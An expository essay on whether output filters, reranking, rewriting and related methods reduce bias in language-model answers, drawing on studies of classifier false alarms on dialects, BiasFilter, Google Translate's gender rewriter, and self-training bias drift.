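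Makers of filters can reasonably reply that the classifier still helps human reviewers. About one in 1,000 of all answers is biased, compared with one in 12 of the flagged answers, so a reviewer who reads only flagged answers finds biased ones about 80 times as often. Jigsaw advises against full automation and recommends that people check its scores. Human review works for a newspaper's comment section, where a post can wait, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, so the filter has to act by itself.

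The harm from a false alarm depends on what the program does next. If it shows a refusal, 999 users lose a harmless answer. If it has the model write another draft, they only wait slightly longer, provided the new draft is as good.

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind built a filter that makes the model redraft. The model wrote a continuation of a text, and a classifier scored its toxicity. If the score was below 0.01, a very strict threshold, the program accepted the draft. Otherwise the model wrote another, up to four in all. If every draft failed, the program returned the one with the lowest score. It therefore always returned a text, even a toxic one if the other drafts scored worse.

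They measured the effect with Perspective, which was not used in the filtering. The model continued each of 100,000 openings 25 times, and they calculated the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The filter reduced that share from 44% to 5% for harmless openings, and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. Human raters also judged the filtered text less toxic than the unfiltered text, and about as grammatical and easy to follow.

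The experiment also supports the makers' argument that a filter is only one of several layers. When Welbl and colleagues instead trained the model on heavily filtered text, the share for toxic openings was 41%. With both the filter and the filtered training text, it was 8%, far lower than with either alone.

As the model's output improved, however, the classifier's flags became less reliable. The researchers asked people to rate continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75. For the most strongly detoxified models, most of these were false positives. This is expected, since the fewer toxic texts there are, the larger the share of false positives among those flagged. The errors were also systematic. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most heavily filtered text, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

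### Choosing among several drafts

Reranking needs no threshold, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much toxicity is too much. The model writes a fixed number of complete drafts, a classifier scores them all, and the program returns the one with the best score. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested a version in which GPT-2 wrote ten continuations and the program chose the one with the lowest toxicity score. The user always gets an answer, but the company pays to generate every draft and uses only one.

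A program that picks the best of ten drafts will still return a biased answer if all ten are biased. If a model gives a biased answer to a question 80% of the time, and the drafts are independent, all ten will be biased in about 11% of cases. With four drafts, the figure is 41%. If the model gives a biased answer 99% of the time, all ten drafts will be biased in 90% of cases. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with toxic openings, which GPT-2 rarely continued harmlessly.

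The choice of draft also depends on the scorer. Many developers rank drafts with a reward model, the kind of scoring model OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found reward models often ranked text in African American English lower and were about 4% less accurate on it on average. A program that uses such a model to choose between two equally good drafts will tend to discard the one in that dialect.

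### Rewriting: the case of Google Translate

A rewriter changes the offending part of an answer and keeps the rest. Google Translate is the best-documented case. Kuczmarski (2018) explained in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that, until December 2018, the service gave only one translation of each query, even when both masculine and feminine translations were possible, and so reproduced existing biases. A doctor became "he", like the soldier in the Turkish sentence, and a nurse became "she".

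Google's first remedy detected sentences that left gender open, then generated masculine and feminine translations separately. The two versions often differed in other words too, so the service could not present them as a pair. It failed to show both for up to 40% of eligible queries. The method also needed a separate detector for each source language, and each detector took a lot of data to train.

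Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, describes the replacement, which works in four steps:

1. The system translates the sentence as it always did.
2. A program checks whether a phrase with no gender in the original has acquired one in the translation.
3. If so, a rewriter produces the same sentence with the other gender.
4. A final check confirms that the two sentences differ only in gender, and the user sees both.

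Google had no ready-made collection of such sentence pairs, so its engineers made one by having a program swap the pronouns in a large body of English text. Because "her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her car", the program generated every possible version, and a language model picked the most natural one. The engineers then trained a small model on millions of these pairs, in both directions, and it produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

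Johnson counts a translation as biased if it picks a gender that the original leaves open. By that measure, the rewriter reduced bias by at least 90% for translations into English from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. For Turkish, it reduced bias by 95%, compared with 60% for the first remedy. When the service showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

These results are excellent largely because the task is narrow. Both versions are correct translations, so nobody has to judge which is prejudiced, and a program can verify that only the gender has changed. A rewriter for an essay about immigration would have no such check. Google's rewriter handled only single sentences, and in 2020 the company still planned to extend it to whole documents. The translation model itself still wrote "he is a doctor", and the rewriter added "she is a doctor" beside it.

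### BiasFilter: scoring drafts while the model writes

All the methods so far can wait until an answer is complete. That is wasteful when a long answer goes wrong in its second sentence, because the model then builds on what it has already written. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, therefore score the drafts at intervals and drop the worse ones early. For answers of up to 512 tokens, their program works like this:

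1. The model begins several drafts and writes the first 128 tokens of each.
2. A reward model scores every draft for fairness.
3. The program keeps the four drafts with the highest scores and discards the others.
4. The model continues the surviving drafts in different ways for another 128 tokens, and the program scores up to eight candidates and again keeps four.
5. When the drafts are complete, the program returns the one with the highest score.

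To train the reward model, Cheng and colleagues began with 3,000 statements about people of a certain age, gender, race or religion, such as "I don't like" followed by the name of a group. They turned each statement into two tasks, one to continue the text and one to reply to it, and collected 30,000 answers from five language models. GPT-4 rated the bias in each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers paired the least and most biased answers to each prompt, had GPT-4 rate each pair again, kept the pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and asked people to check them. This left 4,195 pairs.

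They then took a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained a copy of it to make the fairer answer in each pair more probable and the other less probable. The program calculates a draft's reward by comparing the copy with the original. For each token, it divides the copy's probability by the original's and takes the logarithm. If the copy gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the original gives it 0.01, the result is 0.69, and if the probabilities are swapped, it is -0.69. The program then divides each result by the number of tokens so far and adds them up. A draft scores well if it consists of tokens that the fairness training made more probable. Because of the division by the number of tokens, a stereotype in the last sentence changes the total much less than one in the first.

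Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 800 prompts from a bias benchmark called CEB, again using GPT-4 to score the answers. When Meta's Llama 3 8B continued texts, the filter lowered its average bias score from 18.3 to 12.4 on race and from 15.8 to 9.3 on gender. The filter usually beat six rival methods, but it didn't always help. When the same model replied to remarks about age, its score barely moved, from 19.4 to 19.1, and one Qwen model's score on religion rose slightly.

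A second benchmark, FairMT, has 900 multi-turn conversations of six types. When the researchers applied the filter to GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface, the model gave biased responses less often in all six. Where users tried to trick it into agreeing with a prejudice, the rate fell from 41.8% to 20.6%. But where users demanded answers in a fixed format, the rate fell only from 93.3% to 82.4%, and Llama 2's rate stayed at 88.5%. This is probably the same problem that Xu and colleagues had with toxic openings, since selection can do little when nearly every draft is biased.

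The CEB scores need some caution because GPT-4 rated both the training pairs and the test answers. A filter that had learned to match GPT-4's ratings would do well even where people would disagree with them. The researchers also used a classifier that measures how favourably a text portrays a group, and those scores mostly improved too. GPT-4 was told to reserve scores from 0 to 39 for neutral and balanced text, and the models' averages were already in that range before filtering. A lower average could come from removing a few badly biased answers or from making many acceptable ones slightly blander.

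The sample answers in the paper suggest that the filter removes more than prejudice. In one conversation, the user asks for three possible reasons, innate or external, why people often associate women with sewing. The unfiltered answer says that women are less capable in technical fields. The filtered answer says that gender should not determine anyone's role, which is much better, but it gives none of the three reasons, even though there are several historical ones it could have given without insulting anyone.

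BiasFilter's strongest selling point is that even a firm that only rents GPT-4o can use it, by requesting several continuations and choosing among them. The firm has to train only one reward model, which then works with many different language models. However, the firm pays for text it throws away, and its users wait longer. Shorter segments would give the filter more chances to intervene but require more computing, and Cheng and colleagues found 128 tokens to be about the best compromise.

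### Which methods are post-processing

The drafts that BiasFilter keeps at token 128 become the input for the next 128 tokens, so despite its name, it influences what the model computes later and is not strictly post-processing. Two older methods that Xu and colleagues tested intervene more deeply. GeDi combines the model's probabilities for each next word with those of a smaller model that favours harmless text. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity before it chooses each word.

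| Method | What the program does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Withholds or edits answers that contain listed words | After the answer is complete |
| Classifier with a threshold | Blocks the answer or requests a new draft | After the answer is complete |
| Reranking | Returns the best of several complete drafts | After the answer is complete |
| Rewriting | Edits the answer or adds an alternative | After the answer is complete |
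| BiasFilter | Drops the worse partial drafts | During generation |
| GeDi | Changes the probabilities of the next word | During generation |
| PPLM | Changes internal activity | During generation |

A blocklist can also act during generation, if the program forbids the listed words before the model chooses one.

### False alarms on dialect and on text about minorities

A classifier reproduces the judgments of the people who labelled its training texts. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one on a widely used collection of about 25,000 labelled tweets. It wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this disparity. The classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English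 (94.3%) than on those in White-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because the labellers had marked so many of the African American English tweets as offensive.

Perspective had the same problem. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing to people who speak that way. Sap and colleagues traced the problem to labellers who didn't know the dialect. When they told a new group of labellers which dialect a tweet was in, the average rating of how offensive it could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three quarters of these labellers were white, so a more varied group might have given different ratings.

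In 2021 two teams showed that such errors carry over to language models when developers use the classifiers to clean up the models' output. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked people to compare its ordinary continuations with detoxified ones. Every method reduced toxicity, but nearly all of them also made the text worse, and more so for African American English, where the continuations tended to go off topic. Simple reranking had this effect, as did PPLM and GeDi.

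Xu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They reported no perplexity figure for reranking, which doesn't alter the model's probabilities. The paper's most alarming numbers therefore concern other methods, and people who cite it against output filters should rely on the human comparison.

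The results from Welbl and colleagues also need careful reading, because their clearest evidence of harm comes from filtering the training text. A model trained only on the least toxic 22% of the documents became worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially tweets in African American English and sentences about women and Hispanic Americans. Their output filter caused only a small loss, which was similar for every group.

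A small rise in the average penalty per token doesn't show that an output filter is harmless, because the average can barely change even when the filter rejects most drafts. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a share *e* of all drafts, the average penalty per token can rise by no more than ln(1/*e*)/*n*, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. If a filter rejected 99% of drafts, including nearly everything about actresses, the penalty for a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.05, compared with the model's usual penalty of more than 2, even though a user who asked about actresses would notice the filter immediately.

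### Moderation models in 2025 and 2026

The classifiers in those experiments are old. Companies have had years to fix them but have done so only in some products. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 translate thousands of image requests into five English dialects, then ran them through filters that screen text for image generators. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The score for a request for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the wording changed to African American English.

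OpenAI's moderation service did not have this fault, as it flagged almost no harmless requests in any dialect. Instead, it missed most harmful requests, catching 30.0% of those in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. This gap is much smaller, but it leaves people who use those two dialects somewhat less protected.

To test whether the filters were just reacting to unusual spelling, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard requests, changing them about as much as the dialects did. The typing errors hardly affected the first filter's false alarms, so something about the dialects themselves was responsible. Indian English caused almost no extra mistakes, and Jamaican English reduced the first filter's false alarms.

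The gap was also easy to close. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter of the same design only on standard English, its false-alarm rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When they trained it on equal amounts of all six varieties, the difference disappeared. With just 1% dialect text in the training set, the gap was about 0.1 points. Machine-translated requests are more uniform than real speech, so a deployed filter would probably need more dialect examples. Still, the result favours the makers, who can retrain a small filter far more cheaply than a large language model.

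Filters also make mistakes with the names of groups. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many replies that argue against hatred, and too many reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. Google's service did worst, flagging 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people when only half were hateful. Perspective made the opposite mistake on the same collection of sentences, in which most of the hatred is implied. Across all groups, it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

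Stranisci and colleagues tested three newer filters from Meta, Alibaba and a group of academic researchers, each a language model with about 8 billion parameters. All three flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 30.1% of sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men. It also flagged 38.1% of sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about people who are not transgender. The rates are high because Stranisci and colleagues used only sentences that at least one of four simpler filters had already flagged.

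A higher rate doesn't prove error, because the web contains a lot of pornography about women and transgender people, and some of those sentences may deserve a flag. But two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the three systems flagged, including a remark about a drag queen who seemed to represent the activist Sylvia Rivera. Two readers are very few, and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, the students' judgments fit another result. The Meta system's decisions agreed to some extent with a plain blocklist of sexual words, and the other two systems' decisions agreed with it fairly often, so these large models may still be reacting partly to vocabulary.

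Reclaimed slurs are a direct test of this, because the word is the same and only the use differs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the verdicts of eight language models, four of them built for moderation, with labels that members of the groups concerned had given to 300 posts. Agreement was close to chance, and lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use, though its makers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not posts on social media.

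These errors matter less when a chatbot writes in its own voice. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model belongs to no group and so should not use reclaimed slurs. That is a sensible default, but chatbots also translate, summarise and correct what people write. The same filter would apply to a Black novelist who asks for help with dialogue and to someone who asks for abusive text.

Some newer filters can be changed quickly. Google's ShieldGemma reads its policy as ordinary text each time it runs, so a company can rewrite the rules in an afternoon. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did not allow this in Chance and Chang's test. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for insulting posts too,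 by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed uses. The new sentence acted much like a higher threshold, allowing more harmless posts but risking more insults getting through.

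## Why filtering the output leaves the model unchanged

Even a filter that made none of these mistakes would leave the model unchanged. Critics of output correction therefore argue that companies should correct the model itself. Piantadosi's complaint about superficial masking was an early version of this argument, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give a recent one in *Position*. They borrow the film industry's phrase "fix it in post", which means letting a problem arise in production and repairing it afterwards. They object to post-training as well as to output filters.

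One of their examples is Google Photos, which labelled Black users as apes. Google spent years trying to correct this, then stopped the program from recognising primates at all. This ended the offensive labels, but more than a decade after the scandal the program still could not recognise a gorilla.

Written out in full, the argument against filters has five steps:

1. A filter acts after the weights have produced an output.
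2. The associations behind biased outputs lie in the weights.
3. Nothing flows back from the filter to the weights. So the model is unchanged.
4. Those associations also shape outputs that the filter accepts. So bias continues in use.
5. Developers should therefore correct the model, and not only its output.

The first conclusion, that the model is unchanged, is nearly true by definition, since a program that altered the weights would not count as post-processing. BiasFilter acts while the model is still generating text, not afterward, but it doesn't change the weights either. The input also contributes to biased outputs, as Grok's instructions did. But if two prompts differ only in a person's name and the model describes the two people differently, the difference must come from how the weights process the name.

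Defenders of filters can accept all of this. The dispute is about whether bias remains in the answers that pass the filter and, if so, whether anyone is obliged to change the model.

### What happens to the answers that pass

The simplest filter rejects bad drafts and has the model try again until one passes. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives output *y* to input *x*. Let *a*(*y*) be 1 if the filter accepts *y* and 0 if it rejects it. The user then receives *y* with probability

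p′(y|x) = p(y|x) a(y) / Σ p(z|x) a(z)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *z*. The sum is the share of drafts that pass, which we can call *Z*. The first draft is *y*, and passes, with probability *p*(*y*|*x*)*a*(*y*). With probability 1 − *Z* the first draft fails, and the program draws again from the same probabilities, so the second draft adds (1 − *Z*) times the same amount, the third adds (1 − *Z*)² times it, and so on. The series 1 + (1 − *Z*) + (1 − *Z*)² + ... adds up to 1/*Z*, which gives the formula. Welbl and colleagues derive the same result for filters with a threshold, except that they let a bad draft through very occasionally so that the program cannot run for ever.

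Dividing the formula for one accepted output by the formula for another cancels the sum, and both values of *a* are 1, so filtering doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If the model was three times as likely to write one acceptable answer as another, the first is still three times as likely as the second after filtering.

In an invented example, a company uses a model to write reference letters for men and women with identical records. The model calls the candidate brilliant in 60% of letters about men and hard-working in 35%, and writes something insulting in the other 5%. For women, the figures are 20%, 60% and 20%. The company then adds a filter that rejects every insulting letter and nothing else.

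| Description | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 60% | 63.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Hard-working | 35% | 36.8% | 60% | 75% |
| Insulting | 5% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The filter passes 95% of the drafts about men and 80% of the drafts about women. Among the drafts that pass, "brilliant" appears in 63.2% of those about men (60/95) and 25% of those about women (20/80), so the gap falls only from 40 percentage points to 38.2. The gap in "hard-working" grows from 25 points to 38.2, because three quarters of the women who would have received an insulting letter now receive one that calls them hard-working.

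The filter is still worthwhile, since one woman in five no longer gets an insulting reference. The gap in "brilliant" also narrows slightly, but only because the model writes insulting references for women more often than for men. If 20% of the references for each group had been insulting, with "brilliant" still at 60% and 20%, the same filter would have widened the gap from 40 points to 50.

The filter can also succeed completely. Suppose the model wrote "brilliant" 50.5% of the time for women, "hard-working" 29.5% and an insult 20%. The ratio of the two compliments would then be the same as for men, and after filtering, men and women would get the same mix of letters. So the argument against filters depends on where the bias is. If it is all in the answers that the filter rejects, the filtered output is unbiased, even though the weights have not changed.

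In the original example, each letter that calls a woman hard-working is fine on its own, and the bias lies in how often the model writes such letters. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) distinguish requirements on each text, such as that it must be about sport, from requirements on a whole collection, such as that half the texts must mention a female character. Methods that judge texts one at a time cannot enforce the second kind. A pass-or-filter could even out the compliments only by forbidding one of the two for everybody, much as Google forbade both gendered pronouns in Smart Compose.

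Khalifa and colleagues also show that, of all the ways to rule out the forbidden texts, rejecting and redrawing stays closest to the model's original probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A company has good reason to want this, because the original probabilities make the text fluent. But staying close to them also preserves the odds of "brilliant" against "hard-working".

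One way to impose a balance on a whole collection of texts is to multiply the probability of every text with the desired feature by a constant factor, rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and then train a model to match the result. For the letters about women, a factor of 5.14 would raise the share containing "brilliant" from 25% to 63.2%, the same as for men. This method is not a filter, because the training changes the model's weights.

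### Reranking and rewriting can change the odds

Reranking also leaves the weights alone, but it follows a different formula from rejecting and redrawing. In the formula that Welbl and colleagues give, a letter's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability that all the other drafts score worse. Reranking therefore makes better-scoring letters more likely at the expense of other acceptable ones.

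Suppose the program draws two letters about each person, and the scorer prefers "brilliant" to "hard-working" and either of them to an insult. A man misses out on "brilliant" only if both drafts lack it, which happens 16% of the time, so his chance of getting it rises from 60% to 84%. A woman's chance rises from 20% to 36%, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 48. With ten drafts the gap shrinks to about 11 points, because almost every letter says "brilliant", and an employer learns very little from reading one. If the scorer measures only toxicity, it will presumably rate the two compliments about equally, and reranking will barely change the odds between them.

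Rewriting can go further, since a program that replaced both "brilliant" and "hard-working" with "excellent" would remove the difference from the letters entirely, but not from the model's probabilities.

A developer can also adjust the probability of each word as a model writes. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) trained one small model on stereotypical sentences and another on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. Their program multiplies a larger model's probability for each possible next word by the ratio of the second small model's probability to the first's, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model trained on reversed stereotypes gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.5 and the one trained on stereotypes gives it 0.2, the program multiplies the larger model's probability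 by 2.5 before rescaling. In the paper's example, this method makes "doctor" more likely after "The woman worked as a", and "nurse" and "babysitter" less likely.

Like GeDi, the method acts during generation and leaves the larger model's weights unchanged. It reduced bias about gender, race and religion on several measures. Critics therefore cannot conclude that users still get biased answers just because the model is unchanged; they also need to know what sort of correction the company uses.

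### Whether the accepted answers differ in practice

The arithmetic shows that a reject-and-redraw filter preserves any difference that exists among acceptable answers, but it cannot show that a real model has such a difference.

The reference letters have a real precedent. For *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for letters about two 22-year-old students at the same university, specifying only their names and sex besides. In the printed excerpts, ChatGPT credits Kelly with excellent interpersonal skills and calls her a "well-liked member" of the academic community, while it credits Joseph with leadership skills and calls him a "natural leader" and "role model". An ordinary bias filter would not stop either letter. Yet the study found significant gender differences in letters from both ChatGPT and another language model, Alpaca. Earlier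 research on human-written letters suggests that such differences matter, since employers tend to see words about leadership and initiative as better reasons to hire someone than words about warmth.

A newer test found much less gender bias. For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 descriptions of applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery and gave each one to ChatGPT-5 twice, once about "Hannah" and once about "Eric". Words about leadership and excellence made up 2.15% of the men's letters and 2.11% of the women's. Words about warmth and empathy made up 0.88% and 0.86%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the letters were about the same length.

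Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ChatGPT's letters differ systematically by gender, because women's letters had more auxiliary verbs, more personal pronouns and more words about communication. The evidence is weak. They compared 30 features, not counting the two that check for words such as "he" and "she", and at their threshold one or two would differ by chance. When they replaced both names with "Alex" and varied only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared and a new one appeared, in words about helpfulness and loyalty. But with 30 pairs they could detect only medium or large effects, so they could have missed a small bias.

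The 38-point gap in the invented example therefore doesn't show what ChatGPT does now. Critics have to show, for each model and task, that acceptable answers are biased, and sometimes they can. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), for instance, reports that models wrote more emotional and polite appeals to women and more direct ones to men. It is also unclear what improved the letters between 2023 and 2025. Mao and colleagues suggest that later optimisation and filtering may have weakened the biases in the training text, but an outsider cannot separate the effects of the two. If further training improved the letters, that supports correcting the model.

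### When filtered answers become training data

An output filter does not change a model's weights while the model is in service. It can influence the weights of the next model, however, because developers increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote, and that text may have been filtered.

Welbl and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a model reproduces its training text exactly, its outputs are filtered, and a second model is trained on what remains. This amounts to filtering the original training text. If the training worked perfectly, the second model would have, without a filter, the same biases as the first model with its filter. Real training is less exact and can amplify or alter biases.

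In the example of the letters, a perfectly trained successor would never write an insult, but would call 63.2% of men and 25% of women brilliant. This supports both sides of the argument. The filter has removed insults from the next model's weights, which critics say it cannot do. But the successor would still have the 38-point gap between men and women called brilliant, and the evidence of a problem would be harder to find. A developer who searched the old model's drafts for insults would find four times as many for women as for men, while the same search of the filtered letters would find none. Biderman and colleagues ask whether training on model-written text compounds bias or "launders" it, making it harder to detect. Filtered letters would be a fairly clear case of laundering.

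The filter's errors would also pass to the successor. Suppose that 10% of a model's harmless text is in a minority dialect, and the filter wrongly discards 30% of it but only 15% of the other harmless text. The dialect's share falls to 8.4% in the filtered text. After five cycles of filtering and training, with each model matching its training text exactly, the share would be 4.0%.

Repeated training on a model's own text can also make bias worse without any filter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models write too much of what is common in their training text and too little of what is rare, so a student model can learn an exaggerated version of its teacher's associations. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this on a small model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal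 numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote its own biographies, each continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one. They trained it on those, had it write a new set, and repeated the cycle five times.

After each round, the model had to identify people's professions from real biographies, choosing between two related options such as nurse and physician. For every profession, the researchers took the difference between the model's success rates on men and on women, squared it, and averaged the results. This measure rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over the five rounds. The model increasingly did better on female nurses than on male ones, and on male professors than on female ones. Bias grew before the model became noticeably worse overall. In the first round, the measure rose to 15.84, while the score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round, that score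 had fallen to 32.1%.

The pattern was less uniform than in the paper's summary. When the researchers instead gave the model three real biographies as examples and asked for a new one, the measure of bias reached 18.82 in the second round but fell back to 13.45 by the fifth. The first stage, which used biographies written by people, had already raised it from 10.32 to 13.18, so human-written text can strengthen such associations too. Proskurina and colleagues did not filter the biographies, and they point out that filtering could substantially change the result. Balancing the descriptions of men and women might have stopped the drift, whereas a filter for insults would have removed little from a collection of professional biographies.

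### Whether to judge the model or the whole system

Even if the critics are right that bias survives in some accepted answers, it does not follow that developers must correct the model. People who apply for a job or ask for a translation use a complete service, with its instructions, filters and human staff. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the common assumption that safety is a property of the model, and compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They are writing about misuse, but the same objection applies to bias. Google Translate's model still used "he" for a doctor, but once the service displayed the feminine version beside the masculine one, users had a fair result, and it is hard to identify anyone the unchanged model was harming.

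Xu, He and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *BiasFreeBench* about their own field, research on correcting models. They observe that most tests compare the probabilities a model gives to biased and unbiased sentences, although users see only the answers. This criticism is fair for tests that use sentences no user would receive, but it applies less well to the reference letters. No single applicant sees that "brilliant" has a 25% probability in a woman's letter, but among a thousand women who apply, about 250 will have letters that call them brilliant, compared with 632 of a thousand men.

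The objection refutes the claim that a fair service requires an unbiased model. It does not justify a filter that catches only insults, because the letters the service produces are still unequal. Judging the service by its results requires measuring those results across the whole process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) did this for a partly automated recruitment system at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. It found overall parity between groups but substantial disparities at particular stages and in particular sectors, and human discretion contributed to the outcomes along with the software. Testing only the filter or only the model would not have revealed these disparities or the part human discretion played.

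There are still practical reasons to work on the model, since its weights may end up in services that have no filter or one designed for something else. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that choosing between them takes skill. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly recommends evaluating fairness at each level, partly because tests before release rely on guesses about what users will do. This seems better than working only on the model or only on the systems built around it. A company can correct a bias within a product if it appears only there, but if the same association affects letters, job advice and performance reviews, correcting the model could deal with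 all of them at once, without a separate filter for each product.

That assumes developers know how to make the correction. Biderman and colleagues, who want them to look for the cause in training, acknowledge that this knowledge is still far off. They ask what share of women the training pictures should contain for an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they appear in American labour statistics. Matching the statistics is not enough, and they say no current training method produces the desired result. They also accept that short-term repairs are often necessary, and want a better understanding of training to supplement them. Their paper is therefore a stronger argument for research than for removing filters today.

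### Why a model may need to know stereotypes

Correcting the model could also go too far. If developers completely erased the association between Muslims and terrorism, the model could no longer explain the prejudice to a student, translate a novel in which a character expresses it, or notice it in a sentence that avoids the obvious words. A reader who doesn't know the racist theories behind the remark about melanin and human worth would probably miss what is wrong with it. A language model also needs to know about such prejudices to filter outputs or check its own answers for them.

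The method of Tong and colleagues depends explicitly on knowledge of stereotypes. Their program can push the larger model away from stereotypes only because they trained a small model to produce them, using several hundred sentences each about gender and race and nearly a thousand about religion. The method also uses a model trained on reversed stereotypes, but they tried a version without it for cases where the reverse is unclear. With three groups and three stereotypes, for example, each group has two possible "opposites". In that version, only the stereotyped model had special training. Because that model can be separate from the larger one, the method does not prove that the larger model must also contain knowledge of the stereotypes.

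*BiasFreeBench* reports a more direct test, in which researchers let a model answer a question, then asked it to look for bias in its answer and try again. The questions gave too little information for a definite reply. One described an office shared by a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair, and asked who was productive. Llama 3.1 chose the jogger. Asking for a second attempt raised that model's share of bias-free answers from 52.4% to 82.7%, and GPT-4o mini's from 46.9% to 79.2%. With their weights unchanged, the models apparently detected many of the stereotypes they had just used.

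The request to look for bias may simply have made the models answer "I can't tell" more often. Because the questions were all unanswerable, a model that gave this answer every time would have scored 100% without recognising any bias. The score also counts an answer as bias-free if it picks the wheelchair user, which is no better supported than picking the jogger. To test whether the models were recognising bias or just avoiding an answer, the researchers would have needed questions with enough information for a definite answer, and they left those out.

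Even so, the objection changes what critics should ask for. A model can contain the information that people think women are less brilliant than men without using it to describe a particular woman, so critics can reasonably demand that developers stop that use but keep the information. Pre-training does little to separate the two, since "women are less brilliant" and "he wrongly believed that women are less brilliant" both teach the model to predict "brilliant" after "women are less". Whether later training can separate them, or only teaches the model when to leave the stereotype out of its output, depends on what happens inside the model.

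## Whether bias remains inside the model after correction

An output filter cannot remove a model's associations. Further training might remove them, or it might only keep them out of most answers, much as a filter does. Researchers first encountered this problem with word vectors, several years before ChatGPT.

### Removing gender from word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents one word. A program computes the numbers from the words that tend to appear nearby in a large collection of text, so words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular set of vectors, with 300 numbers per word, computed from Google News articles in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* The difference between two vectors often captures a relation between the words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the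 difference between "king" and "queen", and also to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to gender. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", calculated the difference within each pair, and extracted the direction that the ten differences had most in common. Call this direction *g*, and give it length 1. For a word vector *w*, also of length 1, the product *w*·*g* (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) measures how far the word leans towards the female or the male side. To neutralise a word such as "nurse", the researchers subtracted that part of its vector:

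w′ = w − (w·g)g

They then rescaled the result to length 1. In an invented example with three numbers per word, suppose *g* is (1, 0, 0), "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Both words lean female by 0.6. After the correction they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), and neither leans female or male. A further step, called equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutralised word is equally similar to both. Before that step, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather".

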